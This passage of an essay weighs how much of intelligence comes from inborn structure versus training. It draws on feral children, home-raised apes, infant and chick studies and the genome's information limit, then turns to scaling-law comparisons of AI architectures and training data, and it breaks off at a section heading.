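Chollet cited the example of feral children to argue that intelligence is always part of a larger system. He reasoned that if a human brain achieves so little without human culture, much of human intelligence must lie outside the brain, and nobody could make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone.

Yudkowsky's reply, published by MIRI, draws an analogy with eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in an animal that grows up in the dark. Light was always there while animals were evolving, so their genes came to rely on it for normal development. The damage therefore doesn't show that the brain starts out blank and gets all its instructions for seeing from the world. If one childhood in ten had passed in darkness, Yudkowsky argues, evolution would probably have found another way, such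 as a retina that sends made-up shapes to the brain. Something similar does happen in many mammals, whose retinas produce waves of activity before they can see. Children have likewise always grown up among people. Genes that relied on this would leave an isolated child badly damaged, even if what the child missed contained little information.

Henrich argues, for example, that people have small guts and weak jaws because our ancestors cooked for a very long time, and that people now do badly on a completely raw diet. We depend on fire, although the instructions for making a fire would fit on a page.

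This seems right, and if so, the inference from feral children fails. But Yudkowsky's argument shows only that we can't use the harm from deprivation to measure how much information culture contains. It may still contain a lot. Burke and Wills are better evidence for Chollet, because they had grown up normally and still didn't know how to prepare nardoo. A brain doesn't need that knowledge to finish developing, and nobody supposes that it is in the genes.

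Yudkowsky's other example is Go. Human players learn from a huge number of past games and from stronger opponents, and nobody who had to reinvent the game alone would beat a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo also started from records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation must have taught itself in a similar way, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

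So a good enough learner can sometimes produce its own lessons. But Go is unusually favourable, because the rules give the program a definite result at the end of every game. Someone who tries a new way of preparing nardoo may not find out for weeks whether it is safe, and may never learn which step mattered.

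## How much has to be built in before teaching can work?

Orphanages and isolated childhoods show what happens to a human brain when its upbringing changes. The reverse test is to raise a different brain, such as an ape's, the way people raise a child. If training accounts for most of human intelligence, that ape should end up much closer to a child in intelligence than other apes do.

### Apes in human homes

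The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg was fascinated by children raised in the wild. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he couldn't abandon a baby to study the effects, so he did the opposite and brought a young animal into civilisation. In 1931 he and his wife Luella began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their ten-month-old son Donald. The two lived almost identical lives, according to Time's *Babe & Ape*. From seven in the morning until half past six in the evening, the Kelloggs dressed, fed, cuddled, measured and taught them.

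Gua was ahead of Donald on most things. She walked upright sooner, and National Geographic's *Meet Tatu and Loulis* notes that she was quicker to use a spoon and open a door. Chimpanzees develop faster than humans, so this is weak evidence about the effect of her upbringing. WGBH's *What Are the Planet's Real Talking Chimps and Gorillas Saying?* (2017) reports that she learned to respond to phrases such as "Get down!" but never spoke, and that Donald began to copy the bark she gave when she saw an orange. The Kelloggs stopped after nine months, while Gua was still at an age when many children say very little. But Keith and Catherine Hayes later raised a chimpanzee called Viki for several years and gave her intensive speech training, and she learned to say about four words.

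Chimpanzees may have struggled to speak partly because their vocal tract differs from ours, so later researchers tried sign language. In 1973 Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, placed a baby chimpanzee called Nim with a New York family. Over nearly four years Nim learned about 125 signs, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 strings of two or more signs. The strings had some order, since Nim usually put "more" before the thing he wanted, and Terrace at first thought he had found a simple grammar.

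Then Terrace looked at the videotapes again. *Can an ape create a sentence?* (1979), which he published with colleagues, reports that the teacher's previous signs had prompted most of Nim's signs, and that Nim interrupted far more than a child does. In Scientific American's *Project Nim*, Terrace recalls watching one tape at least a dozen times before he noticed that the teachers were making the same signs a quarter of a second before Nim. He had been looking only at Nim's hands. Unlike a child's sentences, Nim's strings of signs also didn't get longer with practice. The longest was a repetitive sixteen-sign request for an orange.

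Nim may have had a poor education. Dozens of teachers came and went, and much of the teaching was drill. Kanzi, a bonobo, had something more like a child's experience. He was a baby when Sue Savage-Rumbaugh tried to teach his adoptive mother to communicate with symbols on a keyboard. The mother made little progress, but Kanzi picked up the symbols without being taught. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) later gave him and a two-year-old girl 660 spoken requests, many so odd that neither could have heard them before. Kanzi, who was eight, carried out 72% correctly and the girl 66%.

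So upbringing made a big difference to Kanzi, since no wild bonobo follows English sentences. But the girl was speaking in full sentences within a year or so, while Kanzi's messages stayed short and were nearly all requests. Terrace, in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, thinks this difference is crucial. He argues that chimpanzees don't even learn words, because they never name a thing just to share their interest in it, and that an infant who only demanded rewards would never learn language either. Given how much Kanzi understood, the claim about words seems too strong. Still, even the best-educated apes got only about as far as a human child who is beginning to learn language.

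### Where toddlers lead

Henrich's favourite comparison of children with apes helps to show what the apes lacked. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries, in close contact with people. If humans just have more of some general ability, the children should have led by about the same margin on every task.

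They didn't. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On tasks about other individuals, the children got 74% and the apes about half that. Some of the separate tasks show how uneven the pattern was:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
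| Work out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Point to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Track a reward when its hiding place moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Use a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The copying task has a large influence on the result. The social score is an average of three scales, and one of them is copying alone, tested with only three trials per subject. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees is still clear but falls from 38 points to 20.

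Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills make the rest of human thinking possible. But the children also did better at some tasks about physical causes, such as working out where a noise came from. Herrmann and colleagues therefore suggest that the human speciality might instead be understanding causes that nobody can see, including other people's intentions.

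A bigger problem for the education claim is that the test doesn't separate the brain from its training, because the children had already had two and a half years of human upbringing and about a year of talking. In 1993 Michael Tomasello and colleagues found that a few apes raised among people copied actions on objects about as well as children of this age, while apes raised by their mothers did much worse. So upbringing probably explains some of the gap in copying. But evolution can evidently change this kind of skill too. Dogs, which have been bred for thousands of years to live with people, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones.

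### What infants and chicks start with

Chollet's list of what to build into a machine consists of basic knowledge of objects, agents, numbers and space. It comes largely from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants are born with a separate system of core knowledge for each of these subjects and that later learning builds on these systems.

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look, assuming that they look longer at something unexpected. *The Well-Designed Child* (McCarthy, 2007) describes one such experiment with two-month-olds. The babies watched an object go behind a screen and, a moment later, a second object come out of the other side, as if the first had knocked it. Once they were bored, the experimenter removed the screen. In one version the first object hit the second, and in the other it stopped short but the second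 moved off anyway. The babies looked longer when the objects didn't touch, although they had never seen what happened behind the screen. Babies who hadn't watched the event with the screen first looked equally long at both versions.

Two months is long enough to learn something about collisions, though, so this doesn't prove that the expectation is inborn. Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues (2009) tested babies who were about two days old. The babies heard sequences of either four or twelve syllables and looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. It is hard to see how they could have learned that in two days.

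There is also an evolutionary argument for inborn knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* points out that learning takes time and can be dangerous when survival depends on the lesson. For example, an animal that has to learn about cliffs by experience may die in its first fall.

Chicks allow a stricter test, because experimenters can control everything they see. In a study by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, rotating back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, each chick saw its object from a new angle on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks spent more time near their own object in all eleven of the new viewpoint ranges. Recognizing it was difficult because rotating one of these objects can change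 the image on the screen more than replacing it with the other object does.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested the inference that chicks hatch with some knowledge of solid objects by giving the same experience to transformers that process pictures. They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a simulated chick's viewpoint, at ten a second. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects or space, and learned by a single rule, which was to give similar internal descriptions to images less than about a third of a second apart and different descriptions to the rest. Successive images usually show the same object from slightly different angles, so this rule pushes the network to ignore the angle.

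All but the smallest networks matched or beat the chicks, but the comparison favours the networks because their main test used labelled pictures, and the chicks had no labels. To find out whether a network could tell the two objects apart, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output with labelled pictures from eleven of the twelve ranges of view. The networks still did well above chance with labels from a single range, and in a version of the test with no labels.

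The networks and the chicks had roughly similar amounts of experience. Each network saw little more than two hours' worth of images, but went through them a hundred times, for a total of eight million views. If a chick's brain takes in ten images a second for half of each day, it gets about three million in a week. A general learner with one sensible rule can therefore do what seemed to require knowledge of objects. But a chick also has to want to stay near the thing it saw first, which nobody thinks it learns, and the network relied on the classifier for that part of the job.

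### Lessons before birth

Some of what newborns have may be learned in the egg or the womb. Waves of activity in the retina give the visual system something to learn from before there is anything to see. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of retinal waves, simulated with settings taken from recordings of chicks.

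The networks developed three features of a newborn visual system. Early layers became sensitive to the angle of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and their units responded to larger parts of the picture. None of these features developed when the researchers shuffled the images, so the smooth movement of the waves was essential. Newborn chicks also need to see smooth movement to learn to recognise objects well.

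The researchers go too far in concluding that genes need not be given a central role in organising the visual system. Genes build the retina that makes the waves, and they set the timing and the learning rule. In effect, the genome specifies both the learner and its first lessons, so asking whether the result is innate or learned is rather artificial. The experiment also shows only that this process could work, not that brains use it.

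### Can any patch of cortex learn anything?

Across human brains, the same areas are in the same places and do the same jobs. Damage to one small region can leave someone unable to recognise faces but otherwise able to see well. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* acknowledges that this regularity seems to support the view that the mind is a set of inborn, specialised programs.

Cannell answers that position may explain most of it. An area near the incoming signals from the eyes will learn to see, even if it would have learned something else in another position. Reading is a good test, because writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area, yet most readers have one in about the same place. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight, and found that the brain connections a child had at five predicted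 where the reading area would appear. Even the face areas seem to depend on experience. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys whose carers wore masks, so that the monkeys never saw a face, and the monkeys did not develop the usual face areas. So a regular layout can come from regular wiring and regular experience, but the wiring is there before the experience.

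Cannell's best evidence for a general-purpose cortex is a study of ferrets. Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur (2000) operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the ferrets' auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. In a companion experiment, ferrets rewired on one side of the brain treated a light as a light even when only that side could detect it. They saw less sharply than normal, which Cannell suggests could be because the surgery was crude.

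A few blind people provide similar evidence without surgery. They find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Lore Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned two of them and found that the echoes activated areas that sighted people use for seeing. Cannell also relies on the old observation, which he credits to Vernon Mountcastle, that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere. From this he infers that the brain is a universal learning machine, and he estimates that the adult mind is "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct" in terms of information.

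The evidence doesn't show that any area of the cortex can learn anything. The cortex isn't perfectly uniform, since anatomists mapped it by differences in its layers. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023) re-examined the best-known cases of rewiring, including the ferrets and blind people, and argue that the brain was strengthening abilities the areas already had rather than giving them new ones. Sound and vision also have a lot in common as signals, so an area that can switch between them might still be unable to learn other things.

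Gua is a more serious problem for Cannell, because a chimpanzee's cortex is about as uniform as ours and she received much the same data as Donald. Cannell could reasonably reply that her brain was about a third the size of a human one, and that Kanzi shows how much even a small cortex can learn, but size is part of the design. His inference also conflates what people learn with what others teach them. A ferret that learns to see with its auditory cortex has had no teacher, and most of what a child learns about edges, balance and gravity doesn't come from culture either.

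### What fits in a genome

The genome limits how much can be inborn. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position has one of four possible bases, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

A complete wiring list for the brain would need far more information than the genome can hold. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so listing where each of about 10¹⁴ connections goes would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its wiring list would fit into 8 kilobytes of its 25-megabyte genome.

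In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Anthony Zador (2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Large brains need not start out blank, because the genome can hold rules, such as "connect to the nearest cells of this type", instead of a list of connections, and a short rule can lay down millions of connections. The genome can also specify how connections change with experience and what counts as a reward. Zador points out that colts stand within hours of birth and spiders hunt without lessons, and he thinks most of what animals do depends on wiring rules tuned by evolution rather than on clever learning. Having to encode a brain in a small genome may even help, because it favours rules that work in many situations.

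Cannell doesn't show how he reached 99.999%, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose each of 10¹⁴ synapses stores about 5 bits, and experience determines all of those bits. The total is 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the genome's 6 billion bits are about 0.001% of that.

Counting only lasting memories gives a much lower estimate of the learned share. *Part VI. Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter by one of the founders of AI research, cites Thomas Landauer's finding that people store lasting memories at no more than about 2 bits a second. Over a lifetime that comes to about 4 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. The genome holds more than that, so the learned share would be about 40%. Landauer's figure probably leaves out much of what people know about seeing and moving, and most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. So 40% is no more reliable than 99.999%,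 since both depend mainly on what one decides to count.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of importance. Researchers who compared the chimpanzee and human genomes in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences. At 2 bits each, these take up less than 9 megabytes, though longer insertions and rearrangements add to the total. Most of the single-letter differences probably have no effect. Yet something in the genetic differences explains why Donald learned to talk and Gua, the chimpanzee raised with him, did not. Similarly, the code that defines a transformer takes up a few kilobytes, while the weights of a large one fill hundreds of gigabytes. Nearly all the information comes from training, but training wouldn't work without the right code.

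### Baby machines

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argues in a 1997 preprint of *The Well-Designed Child* that what a child learns depends on its inborn mental structure. *McCarthy* (Sparks, 2001) quotes him as saying that people had proposed artificial babies since the 1950s and that every attempt had failed. He blamed the assumption that a baby starts with nothing but its sensations, which is close to Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. In his view, the main features of the world have been the same for billions of years, so no child should have to discover them again.

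McCarthy wanted a robot child to start with the following:

- It should assume that solid objects exist behind the changing surfaces it sees, that they move continuously and that they persist out of sight.
- It should expect things to come in kinds, such as lemons, with properties it hasn't discovered yet.
- It should be able to work backwards from a goal to whatever it must do first.
- Its curiosity should have a focus. The saw marks on McCarthy's office wall contained as much information, in the technical sense, as the answer to what was for lunch, but a child that studied them equally would not get far.

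Sparks, a student, objected that the list leaves out wanting things, without which a child would have no reason to explore at all.

Part of this is now out of date. In 2007 McCarthy bet that a blank slate would take a long time to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, and doubted that any AI system could do it. The transformers trained on a chick's view of the world learned at least to recognise one object from many angles. McCarthy also challenged researchers to build a robot baby that could pass Spelke's collision test without knowing the answer in advance. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) came fairly close with a network that learned by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. Babies look longer at events that surprise them, and the researchers used the network's prediction errors as the equivalent measure. The errors were larger when something impossible happened, such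 as an object vanishing behind a screen. Even a version trained on only a week's worth of video did better than chance. So a designer doesn't have to build in all of McCarthy's assumptions about objects. Curiosity is a different case, because a language model hardly needs it during pretraining, since people have already decided what was worth writing down.

Minsky made a related complaint about what he called baby-machines. Several projects had built one, and each made progress at first and then stopped. He suspected that the programs couldn't invent new ways to represent what they knew. They also needed what he called credit assignment, a way to work out which actions or ideas had led to success. Without it, they would fill up with irrelevant rules.

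Minsky thought neural networks would never become very clever because they store everything as numbers. He also doubted that a machine could learn common sense from the web, since people rarely write down what everyone knows. In his example, Mary wants to buy Jack a kite for his party, shakes her piggy bank and hears nothing. To understand that she has no money, a reader must know that coins rattle, which the story doesn't mention. Language models now handle stories like this easily, so he was wrong on both points.

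But the networks that proved him wrong meet the two requirements he set. Backpropagation assigns credit to a network's weights, and a transformer's layers form new representations as it trains. Researchers had to find backpropagation and the transformer architecture, since neither came from the training data. The baby-machines that stalled were some of the failed candidates Turing had expected.

Minsky ruled out only baby-machines that start "from scratch". He suggested that anyone who disagreed try teaching a kitten to read and write, do calculus or dress itself. A kitten has a cortex, a hippocampus and a reward system, and it learns a great deal in its first few months, but no lessons will teach it to read. Likewise, a spam filter that keeps one weight for each word could train on all of a language model's training data and still only be able to sort mail.

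## With data and computing power held equal, how much does architecture matter?

It is more useful to compare designs that can all learn language or vision fairly well, since nobody proposes to build a general intelligence from much weaker ones. If these designs end up about equally good after the same training, the choice between them hardly matters, and most of the remaining difficulty is in something other than architecture.

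### How to compare two designs

Researchers compare designs by training each at several sizes on the same data and working out how much compute it needs to reach a given score. They use several sizes because one design may be better when small and another when large. If an old design needs 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to reach the score and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. For language models, the score is usually the average pretraining error on text the model hasn't seen.

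Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, known as a scaling law:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

- *L* is the average error per token.
- *N* is the number of parameters, which are the weights the model learns, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on.
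- *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* and *a* describe the extra error from having a limited model. The larger *a* is, the faster this error shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and *b* do the same for the extra error from having limited text.

The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the error worse. Their corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658.

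Take a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. The formula gives 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 8%. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with ten times the compute could use ten times the text, a model ten times as large, or about 3.2 times as much of both:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Error |
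|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 |
| **More text** | 1 billion | 200 billion | 2.328 |
| **Larger model** | 10 billion | 20 billion | 2.333 |
| **More of both** | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 2.290 |

More text and a larger model help about equally here, and a mixture works better than either alone. Increasing just one can lower the loss only so far. With 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model couldn't get its loss below 2.173, because the error from limited text would remain. The corrected formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, while the faulty constants implied about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla, because their other two methods pointed to that ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports a ratio of about 20. The individual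 constants are still rough, though. For example, the standard error of *B* is more than half its value.

If a better architecture only lowers *A* and *B* in this formula, it saves about the same share of compute at every scale. If it raises the exponents *a* and *b*, the share saved grows with scale, so a small experiment will underestimate the saving at larger scales.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that improves with more of it will eventually overtake one that relies on what its designers know. Sutton therefore told researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry and build in only methods that can discover them, which is nearly the opposite of what Chollet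 and McCarthy recommended.

For a while, image recognition research seemed to support an even stronger conclusion, that architecture hardly matters once there is enough data. A convolutional network has a prior about position because it applies the same small filter to every part of a picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and has to learn much more about position from examples. Many researchers came to believe that convolutional networks were better with little data and vision transformers with a lot. Then *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined improvements that others had mostly tried separately into a convolutional network that could compete with the transformers.

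Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks on a very large collection of labelled pictures, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. After some more training on ImageNet, a standard test, these networks matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. The best convolutional network got 90.4% right. Because the researchers compared their networks with published results rather than training both designs side by side, they could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

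*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a similar pattern when it measured how closely vision networks resemble the visual areas of primate brains. Convolutional networks strongly resembled these areas even before training. More flexible designs needed much more data to reach the same level, but the differences shrank as the data grew. So a network's built-in assumptions and its training data can partly substitute for each other.

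Design still matters. Sutton's lesson is itself advice about design, since somebody has to find the general methods, and some of these gain much more skill from extra compute than others.

### Rankings that change with size

Before transformers, the leading design for language was a recurrent network called the LSTM ("long short-term memory"). It reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers after each one. Everything it retains about the earlier text has to fit in that list, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token.

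Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore seems to grow with scale, and that kind of difference would show up in the scaling exponents.

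In a broader comparison, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models with ten architectures, most of them variants of the transformer, on the same text and for the same number of steps. The plain transformer was often not the best at a given size, but it improved the most as models got bigger. The Evolved Transformer, which came out of an automated search for better designs, had a slightly lower error than the plain one at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a clearly higher error at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

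Some designs hardly improved with size. One was the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation. When Tay and colleagues roughly tripled its parameters, from 224 million to 739 million, its error fell only from 2.23 to 2.16. The plain transformer's error fell from 1.75 to 1.61 with the same increase.

These results are a problem for Turing's method of finding a good design by trying one child machine after another. If rankings change with scale, testing small machines with short lessons can lead to choosing the wrong design. Davidson goes further in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), noting that an innovation may do harm at small scales and still be valuable at large ones. Each candidate then needs more teaching before anyone can judge it, so the amount of teaching required can be one reason a good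 design is hard to find.

### Where the progress came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that training a language model to a given level took about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012, not counting any gains from better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the many successive inventions that seem to have produced this reduction.

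The researchers started with a small modern transformer and removed its improvements, such as newer ways to represent a token's position or to keep the numbers inside the network from growing too large. Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so the measured total, including the switch from the LSTM, was 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

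So at small scales most of the 22,000 was missing. Gundlach and colleagues recovered much of it by extending their trend lines to the amount of compute that developers typically used in 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers would have saved a factor of about 352.
- A better balance between model size and text would have saved another 3.7. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers in 2020 to put most of their extra compute into larger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this two years later.
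- The smaller improvements together added a factor of about 2.6.

Multiplied together before rounding, these factors come to about 3,360. The remaining factor of 6.5 could be due to better data, inventions they didn't test, or mistakes in the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain.

This makes one architectural change look very important, but the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest models in the experiment had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times the level where the trend lines begin. Nobody trained an LSTM on that budget. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have done better. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and the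 measured factors of 7.9 and 29 are more reliable than the extrapolated one.

Estimates of yearly progress are even easier to misread. Suppose a developer keeps using the same kind of transformer and trains a larger one each year. The developer's efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a related problem with three well-known estimates that seem to agree on the speed of progress. Two cover the cost of training a model and the third covers the cost of running one, so their agreement doesn't confirm much.

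*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason the useful inventions favoured large scale, which is that developers were scaling up and looked for inventions that would help. If so, the record doesn't show that good designs need huge amounts of compute. There may be designs that work much better at small scale but that few people have looked for.

### The return of the running summary

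Recurrence has since returned in state-space models such as Mamba. Like earlier recurrent networks, these models keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far, but they update it by a simpler rule that lets computers process a long training text in parallel. Because the summary stays the same size, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas attention needs more as the text grows. Relying on a summary also makes these models a little more like a brain than models that use attention to look back over the whole text.

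Roger Waleffe and colleagues (2024) compared these designs by training models with 8 billion parameters on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse on some that depend on exact recall, such as finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt. A hybrid, in which about 7% of the layers used attention, beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

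*Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a later hybrid with three layers that need less computation for every layer of attention. In the company's scaling experiments, it was about 1.16 times as efficient to train as a similar model with attention in every layer. The main benefit was speed after training, when it could generate text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

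Hybrids are therefore an improvement, but they save far less in training than the switch from LSTMs to transformers did. Moonshot AI also had a reason to present its design favourably. A fixed-size summary was good enough for most of the work, as long as the model could also look some things up.

### Changing only the data

Researchers can also keep the architecture the same and change the text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a competition in which everyone trains the same kind of model but chooses their own pages from the same huge web collection. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the DataComp-LM team claims a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own selection, but most of the older web datasets it tested were within a factor of three of each other.

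The most direct comparison of the two effects is a 2026 experiment by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of old and new recipes and text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in learning procedure as well as architecture. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger part of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the pages that would help a model most.

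Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because prediction error would have unfairly favored models trained on text like the test text. With 10¹⁹ operations of training, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

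Patel and Han consider the gains from recipes and text collections mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a lot. If they were independent, changing both should be equivalent to using about 12 × 3.7 = 44 times the compute, but Patel and Han's figure for changing both is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

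The size of the data effect also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the test questions are in ordinary English prose. On a test of programming or law, the models trained on the Pile might well have done better.

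Here are the main results together:

| What changed | Equivalent gain in compute | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Design:** LSTM to transformer | 7.9 to 29 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small models |
| **Design:** LSTM to transformer | about 352 times | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| **Design:** 2019 recipe to 2025 recipe | 3.7 times | Patel and Han, 10¹⁹ operations |
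| **Design:** attention throughout to a hybrid | about 1.16 times | *Kimi Linear* |
| **Data:** one older web dataset to another | mostly within 3 times | Li and colleagues, 10²⁰ to 10²² operations |
| **Data:** older datasets to DataComp-LM's own | 10 times (claimed) | Li and colleagues |
| **Data:** 2019 text to 2025 text | 12 times | Patel and Han, 10¹⁹ operations |

The rows come from different scales and different tests, so the exact ratios between them don't mean much. But the table helps explain why people disagree. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data, and that much of the measured gain could come from a few changes that work better at large scale. Both claims can be true. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the largest change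 in architecture. Among transformers, choosing better text has helped more than improving the design.

This holds at least for small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. A developer who keeps only the best pages also runs out of them and has to repeat the same text dozens of times. Patel and Han add that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping the numbers inside a huge network stable or preventing the hardware from running out of memory. A compute-equivalent gain measured at small scale doesn't include this benefit, because a small run would have worked without the improvements.

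### Good prediction and general ability

Most of these comparisons judge a model by how well it predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defends that measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction error, so both measures rank models in the same order.) He argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

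Tay and colleagues found that models with different architectures can predict text equally well but perform differently on other tasks. Their largest model using lightweight convolutions had 2.3 billion parameters and a prediction error of 1.75, the same as a plain transformer with 223 million. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks called SuperGLUE, the transformer scored 74.0 and the convolutional model 64.1. On questions about a given passage, the transformer scored 86.3 and the convolutional model 72.9. The convolutional model was worse at applying what it had learned, perhaps because it has no direct way to compare distant parts of a text.

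The error after pretraining also leaves out everything a model learns later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same error after pretraining but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the measure an excellent research tool but also warns that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

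The published experiments may also miss the latest progress in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues stop at inventions from 2023, and Patel and Han at recipes from 2025. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same computer code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the acceleration is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method, but doubts it. If the acceleration is real, the figures don't show whether it came from a new architecture, better data or more compute.

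### A family of near relatives

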